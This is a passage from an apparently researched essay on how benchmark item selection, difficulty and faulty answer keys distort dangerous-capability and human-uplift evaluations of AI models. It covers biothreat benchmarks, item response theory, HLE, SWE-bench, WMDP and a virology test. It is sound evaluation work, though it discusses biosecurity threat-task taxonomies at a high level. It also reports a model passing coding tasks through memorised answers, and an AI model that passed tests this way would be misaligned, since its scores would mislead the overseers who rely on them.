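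Selecting by relevance to harm avoids some of these problems, because experts can keep an easy step if the attack depends on it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends tasks that match individual steps on a pathway to harm, with precisely specified human baselines. This rule removes tasks that the experts consider unimportant. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts may, even unintentionally, favour topics that their field already studies widely.

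### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark combines expert judgement of relevance with a search test. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) first worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide the attack process into 9 categories and 27 smaller elements, from deciding to use a biological weapon to avoiding the authorities. The experts then listed activities necessary or helpful for each element, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 117 tasks.

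Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while carrying out these tasks. The non-experts were included to imitate attackers with little training. According to Ackerman and colleagues, such attackers are more likely than highly capable ones to attempt a biological attack, and they stand to gain more from AI. They would also ask more basic questions, and an evaluator who kept only the questions that experts find difficult would discard many of these.

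The researchers reduced the list to 1,361 questions by dropping questions that were easy to answer without AI, made no sense or concerned terrorism in general, and by combining questions with the same meaning.

The next step was to produce prompts, the exact wording that a model receives. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 7,000 candidates from a web-based writing exercise, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. Removing duplicates, assessing whether a good answer would indicate uplift, and checking quality reduced these to 1,010 prompts.

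The researchers therefore did screen for usefulness beyond existing sources. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, explain that a person using traditional search tools can't easily answer any of the kept prompts. They recorded four reasons for keeping a prompt:

- The information might not be on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
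- The information was probably available, but finding all of it would take a long time, possibly several hours.
- A traditional search gave an inaccurate answer.

These reasons correspond to different kinds of help. A model that answers a prompt of the third kind may save an attacker an afternoon, while one that answers a prompt of the first kind may supply something the attacker couldn't otherwise get. If an evaluator reports only the total, readers can't tell how much of each kind of help the model gives.

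In a pilot, 15 experts rated 942 answers from one unnamed open-source model. About 88% scored at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, but only 10% scored at least 6 on all three of accuracy, completeness and potential harm to the public, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. The results were similar for all four reasons.

Ackerman and colleagues treat high ratings as a sign of uplift because ordinary search had already failed on the prompts. That is reasonable as a first screen, but the pilot had no control arm, and selecting prompts on which search failed can exaggerate uplift because some of those failures may be due to chance.

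The pilot also shows how selecting for uplift can conflict with filtering for difficulty. The prompts were hard for someone with a search engine, but the model answered most of them accurately. If the researchers had dropped every prompt that a panel of similar models could answer, they would have removed much of the evidence that such models help beyond what search provides.

Linking each prompt to a task helps readers interpret the overall score. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of a test but correctly answers the 25% that together explain how to complete one weapons task. Despite its low score, the model could help someone with that task. However, as far as the researchers know, nobody involved has ever planned a biological attack, so their judgements of relevance rely on past cases and deduction, and adding more experts wouldn't necessarily fix this.

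### Fixing the rule before scoring

For a claim about danger, it is probably best to select items by relevance first. An evaluator can then drop items that an ordinary search can answer if the claim is about uplift, and use a panel of models to select items if the purpose is to compare models. Using a panel to shorten a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability is riskier, because the items that models already solve may be the evidence that they can carry out part of the attack.

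If an evaluator does use a panel, its members should come from several model families. In Li's experiments, this reduced the disadvantage for models from the same families as panel members, and a larger panel reduced the disadvantage a model got from its own vote. Whether a varied panel also gives a more accurate ranking remains untested.

The models that select the items should also be different from the models scored on them. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering model to measure the resulting test's difficulty. If a developer has to include its own model on the panel, it can repeat the selection without that model and report both scores. A model can also influence the test by writing its questions. Because gpt-oss-120b drafted the questions for OpenTWBench and was then included in its panel, Huang and colleagues mark its score on the leaderboard.

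Fixing the rule in advance prevents an evaluator from adjusting the threshold after seeing which models pass, and publishing it lets others check the selection. The wording can decide whether an item stays. If exactly four of eight models solve it, the BigCodeBench-Hard rule drops it but the MMLU-Pro rule keeps it. Li recommends naming the models on the panel and their families, stating how the rule handles ties, and saying whether the answers used to select items are also the ones scored. Huang and colleagues add the panel's date and publish every item's difficulty, so that anyone can repeat the selection with newer models.

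Dangerous capability evaluators can't always publish their test items. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their full list of tasks to vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack. Evaluators in this position could still publish how many items they started with, how many they kept and why they dropped the rest.

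## Calculating how difficulty changes measured uplift

The difficulty of the items an evaluator keeps also affects how much uplift a study finds. The same help from an AI model can raise people's scores by 3 percentage points on one set of items and by 24 on another. Evaluators can calculate this difference with item response theory, which Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tests.

### One effect at three difficulties

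In the simplest item response model, also called the Rasch model, a test taker's chance of success on an item is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale, with ability describing the test taker and difficulty describing the item. Only the gap between them matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.718. The expression exp(x) means e raised to the power x.

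Suppose people in the control arm have an ability of 0, and the AI model raises this to 1 in the assisted arm.

| Difficulty | Control arm | Assisted arm | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 4 (very hard) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 2.6 | 2.72 |

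The AI model adds the same amount of ability in every row, but the measured difference is small on easy items, because most people succeed without the model, and on very hard items, because most people fail even with it. The largest difference a one-unit gain can produce is 24.5 points, which occurs at a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between the abilities of the two arms.

Dropping easy items can therefore increase the measured uplift or leave it unchanged. In a pool of 80 items at difficulty −3 and 20 at 0.5, the uplift is 7.3 points on the full pool and 24.5 on the hard subset. If the 20 hard items are at 4 instead, the uplift is 2.9 points on both.

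A small difference on easy items can still matter. If an attack consists of ten independent steps at difficulty −3, people in the control arm complete it 62% of the time and people in the assisted arm 83% of the time. An uplift of 2.9 percentage points per step becomes 22 points for the whole attack.

### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

The same effect can also look negligible or large depending on the measure. At difficulty 4, an evaluator can truthfully report either that the AI model adds 2.9 successes per 100 attempts or that it makes success 2.6 times as likely.

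The difference is usually the most useful measure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes. In 1,000 attempts, the model adds 29 successes whether the total rises from 953 to 982 or from 18 to 47. The ratio also shows that in the second case most of the successes would not have happened without the model. But the ratio is unstable when few people in the control arm succeed. With 50 people per arm each attempting one item at difficulty 4, there is a 40% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds, which leaves the ratio undefined.

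If the formula is right, the odds ratio stays the same at every difficulty, so it is the best measure for carrying a result from one set of items to another. But it is easy to mistake for the number of times more likely success becomes. AISI found an odds ratio of 4.7 for writing a virus recovery protocol. That would raise a success rate from 5% to 20%, from 50% to 82%, or from 90% to 98%, all of which are less than a 4.7-fold increase.

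Difficulty also affects how large a study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the one-unit gain at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 60 independent answers per arm at difficulty 0.5, but about 570 at difficulty −3 or 4. A small trial on very hard items will probably find no significant uplift even if the model helps, so that result is weak support for a rule-out claim.

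*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Adding the control arm's success rate would help, because readers need it to convert one measure of uplift into another.

### Selecting items that the control arm failed

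An evaluator who wants hard items may keep only those that people without the AI model got wrong. Using those same answers for the control score then creates apparent uplift even if the model doesn't help.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 items that people pass half the time, and an AI model that doesn't help at all. One control attempt at each item produces about 50 failures, and the evaluator keeps only those items, so the control score on them is 0%. A fresh attempt at each with the AI model succeeds on about half, so the study reports an uplift of about 50 percentage points. If the evaluator also runs a fresh control attempt at each, it succeeds on about half too, and the uplift disappears. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time.

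The error is smaller when the items differ in difficulty. Suppose people pass 50 of the items 80% of the time and the other 50 items 20% of the time. One control attempt fails about 10 of the easier items and 40 of the harder ones. A fresh attempt at these 50 failed items succeeds on 32% of them, so a useless model would appear to provide 32 points of uplift over the original attempt's score of zero. If the evaluator keeps only items that people failed on all three of three attempts, about 26 remain and the false uplift falls to 21 points. Adding more screening attempts reduces the error further, but it can only be removed by using a fresh control arm.

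The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. If an evaluator keeps only the items that a model failed in one attempt, and compares its 0% score from that attempt with fresh answers from experts, the experts will look better even if they are no more capable.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on competition mathematics. The language model Qwen3-8B made 128 attempts at each of 60 problems and failed every attempt on 25 of them. When the unchanged model was run again, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. A common way of counting newly acquired abilities would have wrongly included those 7 problems, or 28% of the ones the model had previously failed. Across 110 comparisons between runs of the unchanged model, the rate was 17.6%.

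Requiring two successes would have excluded all seven problems, which each had only one success in 128 attempts, but this stricter rule still gave a rate of 5.8% over the 110 comparisons. Xu and colleagues instead combined 11 runs of the unchanged model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether a trained model's success rate on each problem was significantly higher. The test found no improvement in any of 11 checks that used one of the unchanged runs in place of the trained model. It found improvement on 36 of the 60 problems for a model trained on a stronger model's answers. A developer who reports that a new model solves hacking tasks its predecessor never solved should likewise run the predecessor again.

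The human baseline in *Humanity's First Exam* probably has the opposite bias, because Kelly and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they used to remove questions people found hard. Accuracy was 80.3% on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. Some of this rise reflects the remaining questions being easier for people, but a new group would probably score below 90.8% on them.

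### How the spread of difficulty affects a score

Comparisons between models depend on difficulty, much as uplift does. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale. A model's score is its average success rate across those items, so the gap between two models can depend on how the items are spread along the scale.

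Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, agent tasks, logic, science, medicine and instruction following. For most benchmarks, 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters attempted each item up to 32 times. For agent tasks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They fitted the formula above, allowing for guessing on multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the difficulties to a scale from 0 to 1.

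They then calculated how far the items would have to move along this scale, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks, and the largest was 0.178. Keeping only the hardest fifth of an evenly spread pool produces a much larger distance, 0.40 on the pool's own scale.

This distance limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison. Suppose the gap between two models' success rates changes by at most 5 points for every 0.1 of difficulty. By Sun and colleagues' theorem, a distance of 0.10 can then change the gap between their scores by at most 5 points, and a distance of 0.40 by at most 20. If the gap on the evenly spread pool is larger than this limit, the benchmark can't reverse the order of the models.

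They default to an even spread when nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ. The theorem applies to any other target, so an evaluator who knows roughly how hard the steps of an attack are should use those difficulties instead.

Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps in the scale where a benchmark has no items. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the range. They prove that no number of repeated runs can reliably detect an improvement confined to such a gap. In the simplest item response model, no improvement is confined this way because greater ability raises success on every item, but a test can still miss most of the effect. With items only at difficulties −3 and 4, the study in the table would measure 2.9 points of uplift at each end and miss the 24.5 points in between.

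To test whether a more even spread gives better rankings, Sun and colleagues selected evenly spread subsets from eight mathematics benchmarks. They compared the order of the models on each subset with their order by average score on the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.890 for the full benchmarks, 0.930 for the evenly spread subsets and 0.895 for random subsets of the same size. About 60% of the average improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three benchmarks didn't improve, so this is only modest evidence that spreading items evenly helps in general.

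Evaluators can also write new items to fill the gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty was close to the middle of a gap, and people then checked the results. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three widest gaps by 21% to 39%. In a dangerous capability evaluation, experts would also have to check that the new items are relevant to the harm.

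### Choosing items near a model's success boundary

An even spread of item difficulty is an inefficient way to measure one test taker's ability precisely. In the simplest item response model, the information an item gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.018 when p is 98.2%, so one item at 50% gives as much information as about 14 items at 98.2%.

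*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats item selection as something researchers can improve, along with how they combine results. Its method chooses items to suit each model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) report in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that the method needed 50 times fewer items on MMLU, but only after its developers had estimated item difficulties from 102 models' answers.

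Wang and colleagues propose a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation for areas where no such collection of answers exists. They tested it on refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following writing constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user. Nine reference models attempted each item 40 times. The researchers kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per category. They then estimated the difficulty of each remaining item.

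A new model then answers items chosen to match its estimated ability. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search program combines requests with features that make them harder, to find items that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models also attempt these items, so that the researchers can place the items on the existing scale.

As a check, Wang and colleagues ran the search on the nine reference models. In 29 of 36 combinations of model and category, the average predicted pass rate on the new items was between 40% and 60%. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The search seems to find the boundary fairly well, though the average reached 83% in the worst combination.

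Results for five other models show why the extra items are necessary. In 7 of 20 combinations, the new model's ability was outside the range of the reference models. For refusing harmful requests, the highest ability among the reference models was 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 4.9 on the quick adaptive test and 3.6 on the full set of items. This 1.3-unit difference is larger than the whole effect of the AI model in the table above. After the researchers added 47 new items near Falcon's boundary, the estimate from all items was 3.3.

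These models had at most 72 billion parameters and the categories didn't include weapons knowledge or hacking, so the method is still unproven for dangerous capabilities. The method also chooses items to match each model's ability, so every model scores about 50% and readers have to compare item difficulties instead of scores.

In an uplift study, the most sensitive items are those whose difficulty falls between the abilities of the two arms. They are good for detecting whether a model helps, but they also produce the largest difference in percentage points. An evaluator who finds 24.5 points of uplift on such items shouldn't present that figure as the typical benefit across all the tasks in an attack.

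A harder test can also show a larger gap for reasons other than its difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but were more than 20 points apart on the harder SuperGPQA. If all GPQA questions were equally difficult, the models' GPQA scores would put them about 0.11 units of ability apart, which would produce a gap of at most 3 points on a test of any difficulty. Chance, faulty questions or a lack of GPQA questions at some difficulty levels could explain some of the rest. SuperGPQA may also test different knowledge.

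### When difficulty is not one scale

The uplift calculation assumes that assistance improves everyone's ability by the same amount on every item, but it may help with only some kinds of item. Suppose an AI model adds 2 units of ability on questions about published facts and nothing on questions about why an experiment failed, and all the questions have difficulty 0.5 for people without help. Success on the factual questions rises from 37.8% to 81.8%, while success on the others stays at 37.8%.

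On a test split equally between factual questions and questions about failed experiments, the uplift is 22 points. A one-unit gain on every question gives a similar uplift of 24.5 points, so the total score barely distinguishes the two cases. But in the first case, the measured uplift is 44 points if an expert keeps only the factual questions and zero if the expert keeps only the questions about failed experiments.

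*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) uses a version of the item response model that allows a drug's effect to differ between symptoms. It estimates whether the effect tends to be larger or smaller for symptoms that patients report more often. An uplift study could use the same approach to test whether assistance helps more on easy items than on hard ones.

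Assistance may also help some people more than others. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment with an average effect of 2. A more elaborate item response model that assumed the same effect for everyone recovered this average when that was true. When the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, the model's estimates were substantially biased, even though the average was still 2. Simple differences between randomly assigned groups don't rely on this assumption, so an evaluator should report them alongside any estimate of ability.

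There is good evidence that a single scale is too simple for some AI evaluations. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three separate abilities explained 77% of the variation between models. The researchers interpreted these as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. Some benchmarks ranked models in roughly opposite orders, because one rewarded refusing harmful requests and another rewarded answering harmless ones. Averaging scores from such benchmarks can hide both abilities.

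The mismatch between human and model difficulty in *Humanity's First Exam* also appears in individual questions. Models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four people had solved, and 93% of the time on questions that one of the four had missed. Models also differ from one another in which questions they miss. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, examined 518 items that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven of the strong models it tested solved 261 of these, and only two items were missed by nine or more of the models, so most of the other failures were specific to some of the models.

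Statistical methods can't always find separate scales for different kinds of difficulty. When Sun and colleagues tried to fit two or three such scales to their 15 smaller benchmarks, most of the fits were unstable. Dangerous capability tests often have few items and participants, so an evaluator will usually need to label the items by skill before the study and compare the two arms separately for each skill.

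## Checking hard items for wrong answers, impossible tasks and shortcuts

The calculations so far assume that every item is solvable and has a correct answer key. Real item pools contain mistakes, and an evaluator who keeps the items that models fail will keep nearly all of those mistakes. When the key is wrong, the grader marks the right answer as a failure.

Suppose 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the 970 sound questions correctly and happens to match 5% of the wrong keys. It fails 97 sound questions and about 28 faulty ones, so if the evaluator keeps only the questions it fails, the faulty share rises from 3% to about 23%. A better model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly fails only about 19 of them, plus the same 28 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises to about 60%.

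If f is the faulty share of the pool, s the model's success rate on sound items and m the rate at which it matches wrong keys, the faulty share of the kept items is

f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − s))

As models improve, 1 − s shrinks but f(1 − m) hardly changes. In this example, half of the kept questions are faulty once the model answers 97% of the sound ones. Using a panel of models can make the problem worse. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that three such 90% models all fail, and the models fail independently, about 1 sound question and 26 faulty ones remain. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so a real panel would keep more sound ones.

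Faulty items also limit the score a model can reach. A later model that knew every right answer would score only about 40% on the questions that the 98% model failed. A developer who treats any score below 50% as ruling out a dangerous capability would conclude that even this model lacks it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a different test from *Humanity's First Exam*, has 2,500 public questions at expert level. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the collection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors, who were offered $500,000 in prizes, tried their questions on several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which graduate-level reviewers then refined and selected.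 The organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so HLE is not a dangerous capability evaluation, but it is the largest example here of adversarial collection followed by expert review.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It concluded from published literature that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required a full accuracy check. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

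The organisers replied with lower figures. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one reviewer's disagreement is enough to count. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how much disagreement counts as an error. The organisers also ran a bug bounty and started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating.

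*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, found similar problems in physics. It closely reviewed 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning, and in 16 of them the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

FutureHouse chose questions by subject, and the physics study chose them by format and type of reasoning, so their rates apply only to those parts of HLE. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the test, and 29% is not an estimate for the rest. None of these audits chose questions because a current model had failed them. Still, every question entered HLE only after models had failed it, and the audits' rates are close to the 23% in the worked example, where only 3% of questions were faulty before selection.

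*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive correction. Outside experts checked each question, answer and reference solution, and several models attempted each question eight times to reveal disagreements with the key. The researchers accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so the 73% of items that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong keys.

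The revisions that affect scoring made a large difference. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions with a revised problem or answer, and from 33% to 43% on all text-only questions. The ratio of these gains implies that about 26% of the text-only questions had a revised problem or answer. The ratio is nearly the same for most of the other models.

These gains may be slightly too high. The check compares a model's answers with the key, so it misses a wrong answer in the key when the model happens to give the same one. It therefore mainly finds errors that had lowered scores. The expert review partly makes up for this.

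Correcting the questions left the order of the seven models in the published results unchanged on the full text-only set, although GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the revised questions. Rankings can be much less stable when models are close to a perfect score, because they fail few sound questions and the faulty ones can determine their order. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that correcting for 88 faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second.

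### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check its code. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept these 500 as sound. OpenAI uses benchmarks like this one to track coding capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, so faults in the tasks also matter for safety decisions.

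OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. It reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the task hadn't specified, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

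The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected from those o3 often failed. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16.4% of the test's 500 tasks if all the unaudited tasks are sound and more if some aren't. Even this minimum is higher than the 5–10% (25 to 50 tasks) that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its own earlier estimate. The two organisations may have counted different things as faults, but the earlier estimate was probably too low.

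A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for legitimate progress.

Models can also pass a faulty task because their training data contained information about it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, edit_only, that the description never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized this parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. On a hard subset full of faulty items, a model that has memorized answers can therefore look more capable than one that solves every sound task.

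OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted this advice after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken.

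These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole public set, and OpenAI settled on about 30%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which was a share of the audited tasks. As a share of audited tasks, the engineers' figure for SWE-bench Pro would be 249 of 286, or 87%. Tasks with known faults make up 16.4% of the whole test in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% in its replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

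Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raised scores. The engineers judged that tests in 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and good guesses or memory could explain others.

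### When filtering removes shortcuts

Dropping items that models answer correctly can also repair a test, if the models answered them for the wrong reason. WMDP is a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing should score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

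O'Brien and colleagues were studying whether developers can prevent a model from learning hazardous biology by removing relevant documents from its training data. To check that the WMDP benchmark measured this knowledge, they gave three other language models the possible answers without the questions. The models scored 50% to 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3, had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorised the benchmark. They removed the 405 questions (31.8%) that all three models answered correctly, leaving 868.

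They then compared an ordinary model with two models trained on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a list. In the last phase of training, the weak filter used a second check to let some of these documents back in.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
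| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Both filtered models still knew less than the ordinary one, so the main conclusion held. But all three models seem to know less hazardous biology than the full test suggested. The benefit of the strong filter fell from 12.9 to 8.5 percentage points, though on both versions of the test it was close to half of the ordinary model's score above chance. The strong filter also lost its small lead over the weak one. The weakly filtered model now scores about seven questions lower, a difference that may be due to chance.

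Some of the removed questions were useful. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, whereas training on less biology should have had little effect if the form of the answers had been enough to solve them. One removed question is about what an influenza enzyme does, and a model with knowledge of virology could pick out the true statement among the four answers without seeing the question. The drop may also be partly because the filtered models are worse at exploiting the form of biology answers.

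As a second check, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each answer without showing it the other choices. They first dropped 197 questions that don't work this way, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on the remaining 1,076, which is stronger evidence that they lack the knowledge than their multiple-choice scores are.

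Shortcuts make a model look more dangerous than it is, while wrong answer keys and impossible tasks make it look safer. Ordinary difficulty filtering tends to remove items with shortcuts and leave a higher proportion of items that are impossible or have wrong keys, so an evaluator has to check for both kinds of fault.

### How to check the items

Independent experts should solve each item without seeing the answer key or any model's answer, because a plausible key can persuade a reviewer to accept it. If an expert's answer differs from the key, the item should get further review rather than be removed automatically. If two experts each independently make mistakes on 10% of sound questions, at least one will disagree with the key on 19% of them. Zhai and colleagues had two outside teams propose repairs and other experts make the final decision.

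When expert time is scarce, statistics can help identify which questions to check first. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind Stanford's GSM8K example, used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed, so experts should also check a random sample of the unflagged questions.

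For multiple-choice items, the evaluator should test several models on the answer options without the question, and try simple rules such as choosing the longest answer. Three models guessing at random would all be right on 1 four-option question in 64, or about 20 of WMDP's 1,273. An expert should therefore review the items flagged by these checks before any are removed, and keep those that the models got right by luck or through real knowledge.

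Every practical task needs a reference solution that someone has run in the same environment and with the same grader as the model. This is especially important in cyber tests, where a known vulnerability may not be exploitable. Many SWE-bench tasks were faulty even though each came with a working fix, because the tests rejected other correct fixes. Someone who hasn't seen the solution should also solve the task from its description, and the evaluator should confirm that the grader accepts a different correct solution and rejects an incomplete one.

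Items that models pass need the same scrutiny as items they fail. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible and 50 can be passed with incomplete work. A model that can properly complete 60% of the other 900 passes 540 of them and all 50 lenient ones, so it scores 59%. If the evaluator checks only the failures and drops the impossible tasks, the score rises to 62%. Dropping both kinds gives the correct 60%, so in this example checking only the failures makes the score less accurate than not checking at all.

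Checking passes also lets evaluators estimate the error rate of the whole test. In SWE-bench Verified, 362 tasks fell outside the audit. If engineers checked a random 60 of them and found no faults, the error rate among the 362 would probably be below 5%, or about 18 tasks. That would put the error rate for the whole test between 16% and 20%.

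## Biology questions: comparing models, novices and experts on expert-selected items

Independent experts can check an answer key by solving the questions themselves, but this works badly when they get most of them wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialities, according to Epoch AI. Several models now score more than twice that. The implications for risk depend on why the experts' score is so low.

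### How the virology test selects its questions

The test had 322 questions when its developer, SecureBio, ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The questions are about troubleshooting, and their answers are meant to be hard to look up. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up through practice and seldom write down. The question writers left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous, though an attacker would probably need some of both.

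LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, covers more routine research tasks, such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. Its ProtocolQA section contains the questions about mistakes inserted into public protocols. Epoch AI considers LAB-Bench more artificial and less challenging than the virology test, and doubts that the inserted mistakes resemble real ones. One advantage of ProtocolQA is that its writers know where each mistake is because they put it there, whereas the answer to a virology question rests on the judgement of a few specialists.

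Models overtook the virologists quickly. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tracked 27 models over three years. The best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 reached about twice the experts' score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that o3 also beat 94% of virologists in their own sub-specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

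If matching the median virologist on these questions meant being able to do a virologist's job, GPT-4o could have done it in 2024.

### Why experts score so low

One reason is that specialists write such questions from their own laboratory experience. Suppose ten virologists write ten questions each. Each virologist can answer all ten of their own questions but only 20% of the others', although together they could answer all 100. A model that has learned something from all ten fields might score 50% while knowing less than each virologist about that virologist's own work.

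That kind of breadth could still be dangerous. A novice who runs into trouble can't consult ten virologists, and a model that can answer half the questions they could may be the best help available. The comparison with individual experts is therefore relevant to the help a novice can get, but it's weak evidence that the model is better at virology than those experts.

The scoring is also strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone with an independent 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly gets the whole question right 23% of the time (0.78⁶). With a 90% chance per statement, that rises to 53%. These scores are close to those of the experts and GPT-5.5, so a 12-point difference in accuracy per statement could produce a 30-point difference on the test.

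Strict scoring can reverse the ranking. Suppose an expert gets five of six statements right on every question, while a model gets all six right on half the questions and three of six on the rest. Under strict scoring, the expert gets 0% and the model 50%. If each statement is scored separately, the expert leads 83% to 75%. The better method depends on the task. Strict scoring is more realistic if one wrong belief would ruin the experiment.

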